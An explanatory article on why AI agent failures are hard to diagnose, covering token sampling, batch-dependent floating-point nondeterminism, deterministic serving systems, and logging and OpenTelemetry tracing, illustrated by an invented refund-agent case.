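# Why failures of probabilistic AI agents are hard to diagnose: nondeterminism, missing logs and post-hoc explanation

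## How an AI agent reaches a decision and why two runs can differ

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and search documents. The model draws its text from a probability distribution, and the tools read databases and web pages that change, so the same request can lead to different actions. This is usually called nondeterminism.

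Two runs of the same task can differ in whether the agent succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a strong agent run ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but on all ten attempts for only about 36%. So on roughly four tasks in ten, the same agent with the same instructions both succeeded and failed. Anyone who investigates one of those failures by running the agent again may well see it succeed.

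### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

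$$p_T(\tau_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $\tau_i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. Changing one token therefore changes the input to every later choice.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, each simplified to a single token. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case to a human, 1.0 to asking the customer for clarification and −1.0 to denying the request. The rows below use these same scores at different temperatures.

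| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

The last column shows the chance that two independent draws pick the same token, calculated as the sum of the squared probabilities. At a temperature of 1.0, one token is clearly the most likely, but two runs still take different first actions more than half the time.

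As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this value picks the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding).

To sample a token, the decoder lays the probabilities of the possible tokens end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, generates a number in that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If the model weights, input text, decoder, seed and arithmetic are all the same, the output is the same. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that demonstrates this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, on an ordinary processor.

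People who build agents on commercial models rarely control all of those conditions, and they are losing control of the temperature. The standard advice for getting repeatable output was to set it to zero, but on some leading models nobody outside the company can do that now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, along with two related settings that restrict the draw to the likeliest tokens; some values return an error. Google Cloud strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature.

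### The agent loop

The text that a model receives for one call is its context. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. An agent program builds this context from a larger body of information, the state, which Hydari and Iqbal write as

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathsf{Tools}_r, E_r)$$

where $r$ counts the rounds. $G$ is the user's goal, $C_r$ the conversation history, $M_r$ memory and retrieved material, and $\mathsf{Tools}_r$ the set of tools on offer. $E_r$ is the environment: the contents of databases and files, the time on the clock, whether an outside service is up. One round of the loop then runs

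$$S_r \xrightarrow{\text{model}} Y_r \xrightarrow{\text{parser}} A_r \xrightarrow{\text{tool}} O_r \xrightarrow{\text{update}} S_{r+1}$$

The model produces an output $Y_r$, which is a sequence of tokens. The program parses the output into an action, $A_r = \mathrm{Parse}(Y_r)$, such as a call to a refund tool. The tool carries the action out and returns an observation, $O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$, which depends on the environment as well as on the action. From all of this the program builds the next state, $S_{r+1} = \mathrm{Update}(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)$. One such round is a step, and the recorded sequence of steps in a run is a trace. (Papers also use "trajectory" or "transcript".)

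The deliberate use of chance sits in one place, the production of $Y_r$:

$$Y_r \sim D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r))$$

$P_\theta$ denotes the model's token probabilities and $D_\lambda$ the decoder with its settings. If the model, the decoder settings, the state of the random-number generator and the arithmetic are all fixed, $Y_r$ is fully determined by its inputs. The environment $E_r$ can still differ between runs, because fixing the seed doesn't stop a database from changing.

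The loop also makes small differences grow. A different token, which in a chat often just changes the wording, can change what the program does in an agent. Hydari and Iqbal describe a data agent that filters customers by `status = 'active'` in one run and by `status IN ('active', 'pending')` in another. The second query returns a different set of customers, which becomes part of the next context, so the two runs are unlikely to converge again.

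### A refund that broke the rules

For example, a shop's AI support agent might be able to look up orders, search a knowledge base, issue refunds and pass cases to a human. The shop's current policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. An earlier policy allowed 60 days, and its page is still in the knowledge base. A customer asks for a refund 45 days after purchase.

| Step | Action | Observation |
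|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Paid in full, 45 days ago |
| 2 | Search for the refund policy | The outdated page: refunds within 60 days |
| 3 | Issue the refund | The payment system confirms it |
| 4 | Write to the customer | Message delivered; the run ends |

The error occurred at step 2, when the search returned the wrong page. With the current page, the model would have compared 45 with 30 and most likely refused. A reviewer who starts from the damage will look first at step 3, where the money leaves, but the reasoning there is sound because 45 is less than 60, so the order qualifies. Step 2 is the decisive error step, meaning the earliest step whose mistake led to the failure and whose correction would have avoided it. Researchers use the term failure attribution for finding that step and, where several agents work together, the agent responsible.

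The run showed no sign of trouble, since every tool call succeeded and the customer was happy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a basic difference between agents and ordinary software, which is that an agent can fail silently and the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

People could disagree about what went wrong even in a trace this short. If the old page carried a date, the model arguably should have noticed it at step 3 and searched again. Others might blame whoever left the page in place, which the trace doesn't record. The definition of a decisive error step resolves this disagreement only once people agree on what counts as a mistake.

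The case is invented, but its elements are common. In the banking benchmark of *τ-Knowledge* (2026), agents must find the relevant policy among 698 documents before they act. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

A real incident at Amazon was similar. In March 2026 Amazon acknowledged that one of several recent failures on its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, and that this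 reference disappeared before the staff meeting about it. The sequence from wiki to tool to engineer to outage is agreed for the one incident, but it is harder to agree on which step was the cause, and Amazon has an obvious interest in the answer.

### Six layers at which runs diverge

Suppose the shop submits the same request twice, getting a refund the first time and a refusal the second. Hydari and Iqbal sort the possible causes into six layers, each with its own remedy.

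The first is sampling. When the model writes a search query at step 2, it may sample "refund policy" in one run and "current refund window" in the other, which brings up the newer page. A fixed seed would produce the same query in both runs if the model, context and decoder settings also stayed the same.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, came close to measuring this layer alone. Six models, all now old, each attempted 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input. Across the 1,140 traces, the order of tool calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments passed to the tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. When two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

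Yagubyan also found that differences in the sequence of tools predicted failure, but differences in arguments did not. Settings with high sequence similarity produced correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. This does not hold for every agent. In the refund case, the two runs call the same tools in the same order up to step 2, and the wording of one argument determines which policy the model receives.

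The second layer is model serving, which happens on the provider's machines. The scores for the same context can shift slightly, for example because of other customers' requests in the same batch, and the provider can replace the model behind a product name. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists batching, silent model updates and changes to low-level software among the reasons commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero.

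Shifts of this size matter only when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model at step 3 gives "refund" and "escalate" almost equal probabilities, a tiny numerical difference can change which one it picks. A shop that runs its own model can fix the hardware, software and batching, but one that rents a model can only ask for a snapshot version, an identifier that fixes one exact set of model weights.

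Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, using temperature zero to turn off sampling wherever the model allowed it. Whether an agent succeeded still varied from run to run across all 15 models. They had to keep the default settings for the reasoning models, so sampling probably caused part of that variation.

Context construction is the third layer. Suppose the search at step 2 returns both policy pages, but the program has room for only one. Which page it keeps may depend on the length of the conversation. If two runs keep different pages, the model receives different input at step 3, even when the customer messages look alike. To hold this layer fixed, the shop has to save the exact context the model received and send it again.

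The fourth layer, parsing and orchestration, is the ordinary code around the model. In one run the program accepts the refund call, but in another the model formats the order number differently, a validation rule rejects the call, and the model hands the case to a human on the retry. A timeout can have the same effect. The remedy is to keep the parser, validation rules and retry logic at the same version and to reproduce the timing where it matters.

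At the fifth layer, tools and environment, the cause lies in the world the agent acts on. For example, if someone deletes the outdated page on Tuesday, Wednesday's run finds the right policy. The refund error belongs to this layer because the model requested the policy through a search tool. When a program fetches documents before calling the model, Hydari and Iqbal count the retrieval as context construction instead. A copy of the knowledge base as it stood on the day of the run, or a recording of what the search returned, would hold this layer fixed.

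An experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggests how much variation can enter beyond the first two layers. They ran three smaller models with greedy decoding and with serving software that gives a request the same numerical result whatever else is in the batch. If this had made the runs identical, each model's average success rate would have equalled the share of tasks it solved in all three runs. For OpenCUA, the figures were 25.9% and 18.0%, and the other two models showed similar gaps. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop environment and its timing. In a separate test, purely cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

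The last layer is the business process, where earlier differences reach customers and accounts. Suppose refunds above a certain amount go to a supervisor. One supervisor remembers the policy change and blocks the payment, while a colleague approves it. No technical setting fixes this layer, and Hydari and Iqbal advise tracing, governing and measuring it across the whole process.

### Four questions about a failed run

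Someone investigating the refund has four separate questions: what happened, which step caused it, why the model chose as it did, and whether it will happen again. Huo and colleagues frame agent diagnosis similarly, asking whether the agent failed, why, and at what point the failure became inevitable.

Re-running an ordinary program usually answers the first three questions together. Suppose the shop had written its refund rule as code, with a limit of 60 days that somebody forgot to change to 30. An engineer enters the same order and the program issues the same refund. Using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program line by line, the engineer can find the comparison with 60, which fully explains the decision. The engineer can also predict that every order between 31 and 60 days old will get a refund until someone corrects the number. Ordinary programs have intermittent faults too, especially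 when several processes run at once or a network is involved, and testers have long complained of "flaky" tests that pass and fail with no change to the code. But engineers treat those as exceptions.

With the agent, the four questions need separate answers. When the investigator submits the old request again, the search returns the current page and the model refuses the refund. This doesn't establish what happened in the first run. For that, the investigator needs a record of the first run, including the page that the search returned.

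The record alone does not show which step caused the outcome. To work that out, the investigator has to judge what would have happened if step 2 had gone differently, or find a way to test this.

On the third question, the model may have left stated reasoning, the text it writes before it acts, saying that the order fell within a 60-day window. Such text may not describe what actually produced the choice. Even if it does here, it could do so without mentioning that the page was out of date.

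Answering the fourth question requires estimating how often the fault occurs. Suppose the search returns the old page in one run out of ten. An investigator who re-runs the request five times has a probability of $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of seeing five correct refusals, and may close the case without fixing the fault.

Three programmes address this problem. The first would make agents repeatable, the second would record everything they do, and the third would move important decisions into explicit rules and measure how often the remaining decisions go wrong. Their supporters disagree over whether re-running a failure shows its cause, whether reviewers can find the faulty step, whether explanations given afterwards are true, and whether investigators get the records they need.

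## The case for making agents repeatable

Supporters of the first programme regard nondeterminism as an engineering fault that can be removed. With a fixed seed, even sampling repeats exactly, so any remaining variation must come from the server's arithmetic or the agent's surroundings, and engineers can in principle control both. Much of the later work starts from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Engineers are tempted to dismiss small numerical differences because their systems are "probabilistic" anyway, an attitude Horace He calls "defeatism".

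Engineers could debug a repeatable agent like ordinary software. Suppose the shop restores its knowledge base to its state on the day of the wrong refund. If the agent repeats exactly, an engineer who resubmits the request gets the same search query, outdated page and payment every time. The engineer can then remove the page and rerun the request to see whether the agent still issues the refund, instead of inferring from five good runs that the fault is probably gone. The shop can also keep the case as a regression test and run it after every change to check that the fault has not returned.

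### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but the output can still vary because the model's token scores differ slightly between runs.

This begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of digits and an exponent. If the format has room for three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Which digits the computer drops depends on the order in which it adds. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

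$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In ordinary arithmetic, both expressions equal 0.1. On the left, the computer first adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$, which has 21 digits. The format holds only about 16 digits, so rounding removes the 0.1 and the sum is still $10^{20}$. Subtracting $10^{20}$ then gives zero. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. Horace He also shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

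A model computes its scores from many long sums, so the order of addition matters. Multiplying the same two matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time, and the operations a model normally uses to generate text don't add numbers in order of arrival. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that it is mostly wrong to explain changes in the order, as many people do, by saying that a GPU works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them in whatever order they finish.

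The order of the additions changes with the number of requests that the server processes together. Servers group requests from many customers into batches because this is far more efficient. For each mathematical operation, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, which divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the work between two processors to keep half the GPU from sitting idle, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests arrive together, each processor has enough to do with whole rows, so the kernel computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two results may differ in their last digits.

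The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control. The server may be deterministic, in that the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers, but the answers look random to a customer who sees only one of those requests.

Those last digits matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question twice on different hardware or batch settings. In one answer it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The decoder chose a different word each time, so the model was continuing a different text from then on.

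*Beyond Reproducibility* reports that this numerical noise was about the same size in all four models and on all the hardware it covers. If that holds generally, some models are less stable than others because they produce more near-ties or longer answers, not because they have more noise. Agents tend to write a lot, which would make them less stable.

### How often the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Horace He replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were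 the same.

The Feynman answers differ mostly in wording. Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences affect results. They gave four small, now old models five tests of mathematics and programming, using greedy decoding. They ran each test on twelve configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). They also compared three number formats. BF16, which is common in practice, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32 keeps about seven.

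On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy varied across the twelve configurations with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, which is fewer than three problems, and zero in FP32. MATH500, a larger test, shows more clearly how common divergence is. The same model's answers diverged somewhere on more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation, but the measurements don't depend on which side is right.

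Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and FP32 doubles both the memory and the time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

The text of a solution can change without changing the answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. The load alone changed the text of 790 solutions but only 33 final answers. Such changes in text are less likely to be harmless in agents.

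### How small differences add up over a run

Suppose each step of an agent's run has a probability of 0.99 of coming out exactly as it did before, and the steps are independent. The probability that a run of 50 steps repeats exactly is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If each step of an agent's run independently has a 0.99 probability of matching the original, about four in ten 50-step runs would differ somewhere. For 200 steps, the probability of an exact repeat falls to 0.13. To repeat a 50-step run exactly 95% of the time, each step would have to match with a probability of about 0.999. Even 0.99 is demanding, because a 500-token step falls to that level if one token in 50,000 differs.

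The calculation doesn't require steps to be independent if 0.99 is read as the probability that a step matches given that all earlier steps did, because later matches make no difference once two runs have diverged. It does assume that every step carries the same risk of divergence, which isn't true of real runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports repeated runs of clinical agents that place medical orders. In three of the four test conditions, the typical pair of runs differed from the start. Perhaps the first move often has the most reasonable alternatives.

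Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two agent programs. They repeated every evaluation ten times. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems across repeated evaluations. Scores at temperature zero were never less variable than scores at the models' recommended settings. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then pursued different solutions. Some of this variation may come from the tools and their timing, whose effects the study did not separate from those of the arithmetic.

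### Removing the variation and what it costs

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests share its batch. Horace He achieved this by rewriting the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that each always adds in the same order. The hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. These sums can be so long that the software has to split them up to keep the GPU busy, and the usual software chooses the number of pieces based on the load. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so a list of 1,000 numbers always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

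Fixed kernels are slower because they can't be adjusted to each workload. In a test with 1,000 short requests, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 and an improved one took 42. Within a year, the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offered deterministic modes based on the idea.

These deterministic modes slow down every request in a batch, including those from customers who don't need repeatability. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this in SGLang. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

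The alternative, LLM-42, relies on flips being rare. In a test that ran 350 requests first alone and then on a busy server, hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. LLM-42 generates text in the normal fast way and checks it afterwards. It recalculates a fixed number of recent tokens with a fixed order of addition, keeps those that match, and continues from the first mismatch. The customer receives only checked tokens. More than half of the requests never had to go back, and even when every request was deterministic, the system recomputed at most 11% of the tokens.

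Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size. It reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This works well on a busy server, but with a single real request it is slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch has more than 64 places. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar design that fixes the batch size for each installation.

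In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote a new serving program and a computer-checked proof that a request's scores depend only on its own text. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, such as the compiler that translates the kernels for the GPU.

Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch still affects the result because the serving program uses the batch to choose which kernel to run and with what settings. Detent analyses that choice, finds the few values through which the batch can influence it, and holds them constant. For one 70-billion-parameter model, it had to hold six values constant.

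| System | Speed | What stays the same | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42, January 2026, Gond and colleagues | 911 tokens per second in the test above, against 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode | The tokens of every request that the customer marks as deterministic | All other requests |
| CoRun, August 2026, Zhao and colleagues | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | The tokens, whatever else is running and in whatever order requests arrive | Different hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among GPUs |
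| Vosti, September 2026, Qin and colleagues | Generates text 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than normal serving | The scores and tokens, including when the server splits a prompt or reuses stored work | More than one GPU; different hardware, compilers or number formats |
| Detent, November 2026, Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | The scores and tokens, whatever else is in the batch | A different installation, model or set of fixed values |

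The speeds come from different hardware and baselines, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But Xin and colleagues tested Detent against their own adaptation of LLM-42 on a live server. LLM-42's median response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic and Detent made all of them deterministic. For long documents processed offline, LLM-42 was slightly faster when no more than a fifth of the requests were deterministic.

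By these figures, the slowdown from repeatable serving shrank from large to modest within about a year. But Detent's speed depends on tuning the fixed values to the server's usual traffic. One model took up to 4.17 times as long with values tuned for a different kind of traffic. New values can also change the output, so a provider that retunes its servers must keep the old values if it wants to repeat old runs.

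### Gaps in the existing deterministic modes

How fully the remedy works depends on which conditions vary. A server may split a long prompt into pieces, or store its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next message. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of the attention kernel. They varied the batch, the prompt splitting and the reuse of stored work, and checked whether the scores matched bit for bit.

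With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. When the server split prompts differently, for example, neither of vLLM's versions matched in any of 90 comparisons.

One of these tests is directly relevant to debugging. In the original run, an agent's model generates its text one token at a time. When an engineer later submits the saved context, the server processes those same tokens in bulk. With Llama, one version of SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same scores for both methods in only 3 of 384 comparisons. An engineer who reopened a run this way would therefore start with slightly different numbers.

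A mismatch in the last digits often leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say it need not be a bug. Xin and colleagues found that both deterministic modes passed all their tests of changing batches with two larger models, but that SGLang's seeded sampling changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling restriction. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models. Anyone who relies on a deterministic mode should therefore test it with their own model and under the conditions they expect to change.

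### Objections and replies

Critics of this programme point out that only a model's provider can install these systems, not a company renting the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation from 2024 in which OpenAI offered customers a seed but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

Supporters can reply that providers have their own reasons to solve the problem. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's attempts at a task and another calculates how probable those attempts were. If the two programs round differently, training can fail. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe known to have this problem. With standard software, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps, but with Detent, training stayed stable. According to Qin and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant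 kernels into its training software. LLM-42 shows that providers could also sell repeatability to customers one request at a time, but they don't have to, so the objection still holds for people who rent their models today.

Some models also don't accept a temperature setting. Customers using one recent model can adjust how much effort it makes but can't stop it from thinking before it answers, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

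An agent can be repeatable without running at temperature zero. If the arithmetic is fixed, reusing the same random seed is enough. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1.0, and all of them repeated bit for bit when other requests shared the batch. Throughput was 8–16% lower than with standard software. Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of its problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Customers need a provider that honours the seed and keeps the model unchanged.

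Agents are also hard to repeat because the world outside the model changes. A repeatable model that receives a different policy page will give a different answer, as it should. Even trivial differences in the input can change the output. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of models talked to one another, and their conversations differed in meaning between runs even at temperature zero. Each run had given the agents new names and identifiers, which became part of the context.

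A developer can easily keep names and identifiers the same between runs, but not another company's database or a live web page. Developers usually handle this by recording what the tools returned and feeding it back when they re-run the agent. Without those recordings, runs can still differ even if the model's arithmetic is repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' desktop agents still varied from run to run with greedy decoding and batch-invariant serving.

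Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of making a language model give one fixed output per prompt. They argue that a model represents a distribution of possible outputs, and that reducing it to a single output hides what people most need to know about it. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives identical output. Distributional reproducibility means that different outputs keep appearing with the same frequencies. Semantic stability means that the meaning or result stays the same even if the words change. They would prioritize the last two over bitwise determinism.

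Their concern is greatest for rare, dangerous outputs. Suppose the shop's agent, at its normal temperature, approves a certain kind of improper refund with a probability of 0.02. Under greedy decoding it would always choose the more likely refusal, so a tester would never see the error. In normal use, 10,000 such requests would lead to about 200 improper refunds. *Same Patient, Different Order* describes a related problem with the clinical agents. Within some groups of identical runs, every run received the same pass-or-fail verdict although the agents had placed different medical orders. One repeatable run would have shown only one of those orders.

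This is a good argument against judging an agent by a single greedy run, but a weaker one against repeatability. A tester can run the agent with 1,000 different seeds to see the range of its behaviour, then repeat exactly any run that went wrong. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism "extremely valuable" for debugging and regression testing. Removing numerical noise should also make the distribution of behaviour easier to study, since Yuan and colleagues warn that measured variation mixes the model's own uncertainty with rounding error.

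Joshi and colleagues also note that determinism makes an exploit reliable once somebody has found it. This is a drawback if attackers can choose the seed or if the model always decodes greedily. A provider could reduce the risk by drawing a secret seed for each request and logging it.

The last objection is that an exact repeat shows what happened but not why. A model produces its output through billions of multiplications that come out the same each time, with no line of code that compares the age of the order with 60. Determinism also doesn't make the output right. Qin and colleagues observe that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

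Supporters answer that exact repetition makes controlled experiments possible. If the engineer changes only the policy page and the refund disappears, server load can't be the explanation. But even a small edit to the context changes all the scores the model computes after it, so the edit can reverse a choice between two nearly tied options for reasons unrelated to its meaning. One changed result is therefore weak evidence about the cause, even when the model's arithmetic is repeatable.

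## The case for fuller logs and version records

An engineer can't repeat a run whose inputs are lost. The policy page as it read on the day of the run, the exact context and the random seed exist while the agent is running, but most of this disappears afterwards unless a program saves it. Supporters of the second programme therefore want to begin by saving this information.

Advocates of fuller logs claim that most agent failures stay unexplained because nobody recorded the facts, and that the obscurity of language models matters much less. In the refund case, anyone who can read the page the search returned will understand the payment within a minute. Without that page, an investigator may blame the model for ignoring a policy it never received. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, make a similar complaint about public databases of AI incidents, which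 rely on news articles and voluntary submissions and so lack activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues don't estimate how many failures better records would explain, so "most" is still a conjecture.

Better records also depend less on the model's provider than repeatability does, because a company that rents its model can still save all the text it sends to the model and receives back.

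### What a sufficient record holds

Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, including the ordinary code around the model. For an agent like the shop's, that means logging the following:

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact context of each model call | To tell whether the model ignored a rule or never received it |
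| The model's output, with any stated reasoning | To compare what the model requested with what the program did |
| Tool arguments and results | To find calls that succeeded but returned the wrong thing |
| Retrieved documents, with their text and version | To read a page that somebody has since edited or deleted |
| Settings, such as the temperature and seed | To send the same request again |
| Timings | To find timeouts, and to tell whether a page changed before or after the agent read it |
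| Permissions | To establish whether the agent was allowed to act, and with whose credentials |
| Human approvals | To know who approved an action and what information they had |
| Links between dependent steps | To follow a wrong fact from the place where it entered to the damage |

Some of these facts lie outside the agent's activity. Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. In their example, the log of an agent that operates a web browser may consist of screenshots, which don't show whether the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

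Recording the exact context looks expensive, because an agent typically sends the model its whole history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the contexts of a 50-step run contain

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}550{,}000$$

tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A program can avoid most of this cost by saving each new piece of text once and noting which pieces went into each call, and in what order. It should also save a hash of the full context, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If an investigator rebuilds the context from the pieces and gets the same hash, it is the text the model received.

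### Traces and spans

Engineers had a version of this problem before language models. One click in an online shop can set off calls between dozens of programs on different machines, each with its own log, and engineers have to work out which entries belong together. They usually do this with distributed tracing. Each program records an operation as a span, which has a name, a start and end time, a status and a list of details called attributes. The span also has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it (its parent) and an identifier shared by all spans from the same request. Programs pass these identifiers along with their calls. The spans from one request form a trace, which software can display as a tree.

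This is easy to apply to agents. Claude Code, a coding agent, uses spans to connect a user's prompt to the model requests and tool runs it triggers, so Anthropic's customers can view them as a single trace. For the refund, the top span would cover the whole run, with a span below it for each model call and tool call.

The tree shows which operation started which, but not which information went into a decision. The policy search and the payment would both appear as children of the run, with no line between them, although the payment depended on the search. If one agent works in sequence, an investigator can find this connection by reading the context at step 3. If several agents work at the same time and exchange results, the order of events doesn't reliably show such connections, so the program has to record which result it passed to which call.

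### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Most work on a common format happens in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces and other monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details of model calls, document searches and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* divides these details into those that software should normally record and those that a developer has to switch on.

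| Operation | Normally recorded | Only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, temperature, any seed, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, conversation, output, tool definitions |
| Document search | Provider, identifier of the data source | Query, documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name, type and description, identifier of the call | Arguments, result |

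The right-hand column contains nearly everything that would explain the refund. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, and companies may need stricter access rules for them than for ordinary monitoring data. For live systems, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This version of the conventions does not yet include a standard way to write that reference.

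Opting in may not be enough either, because the conventions require only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If somebody corrects the policy page after the refund, an investigator who follows the identifier will find the corrected text. For these three operations, the conventions also define no field for permissions, human approvals or prompt versions.

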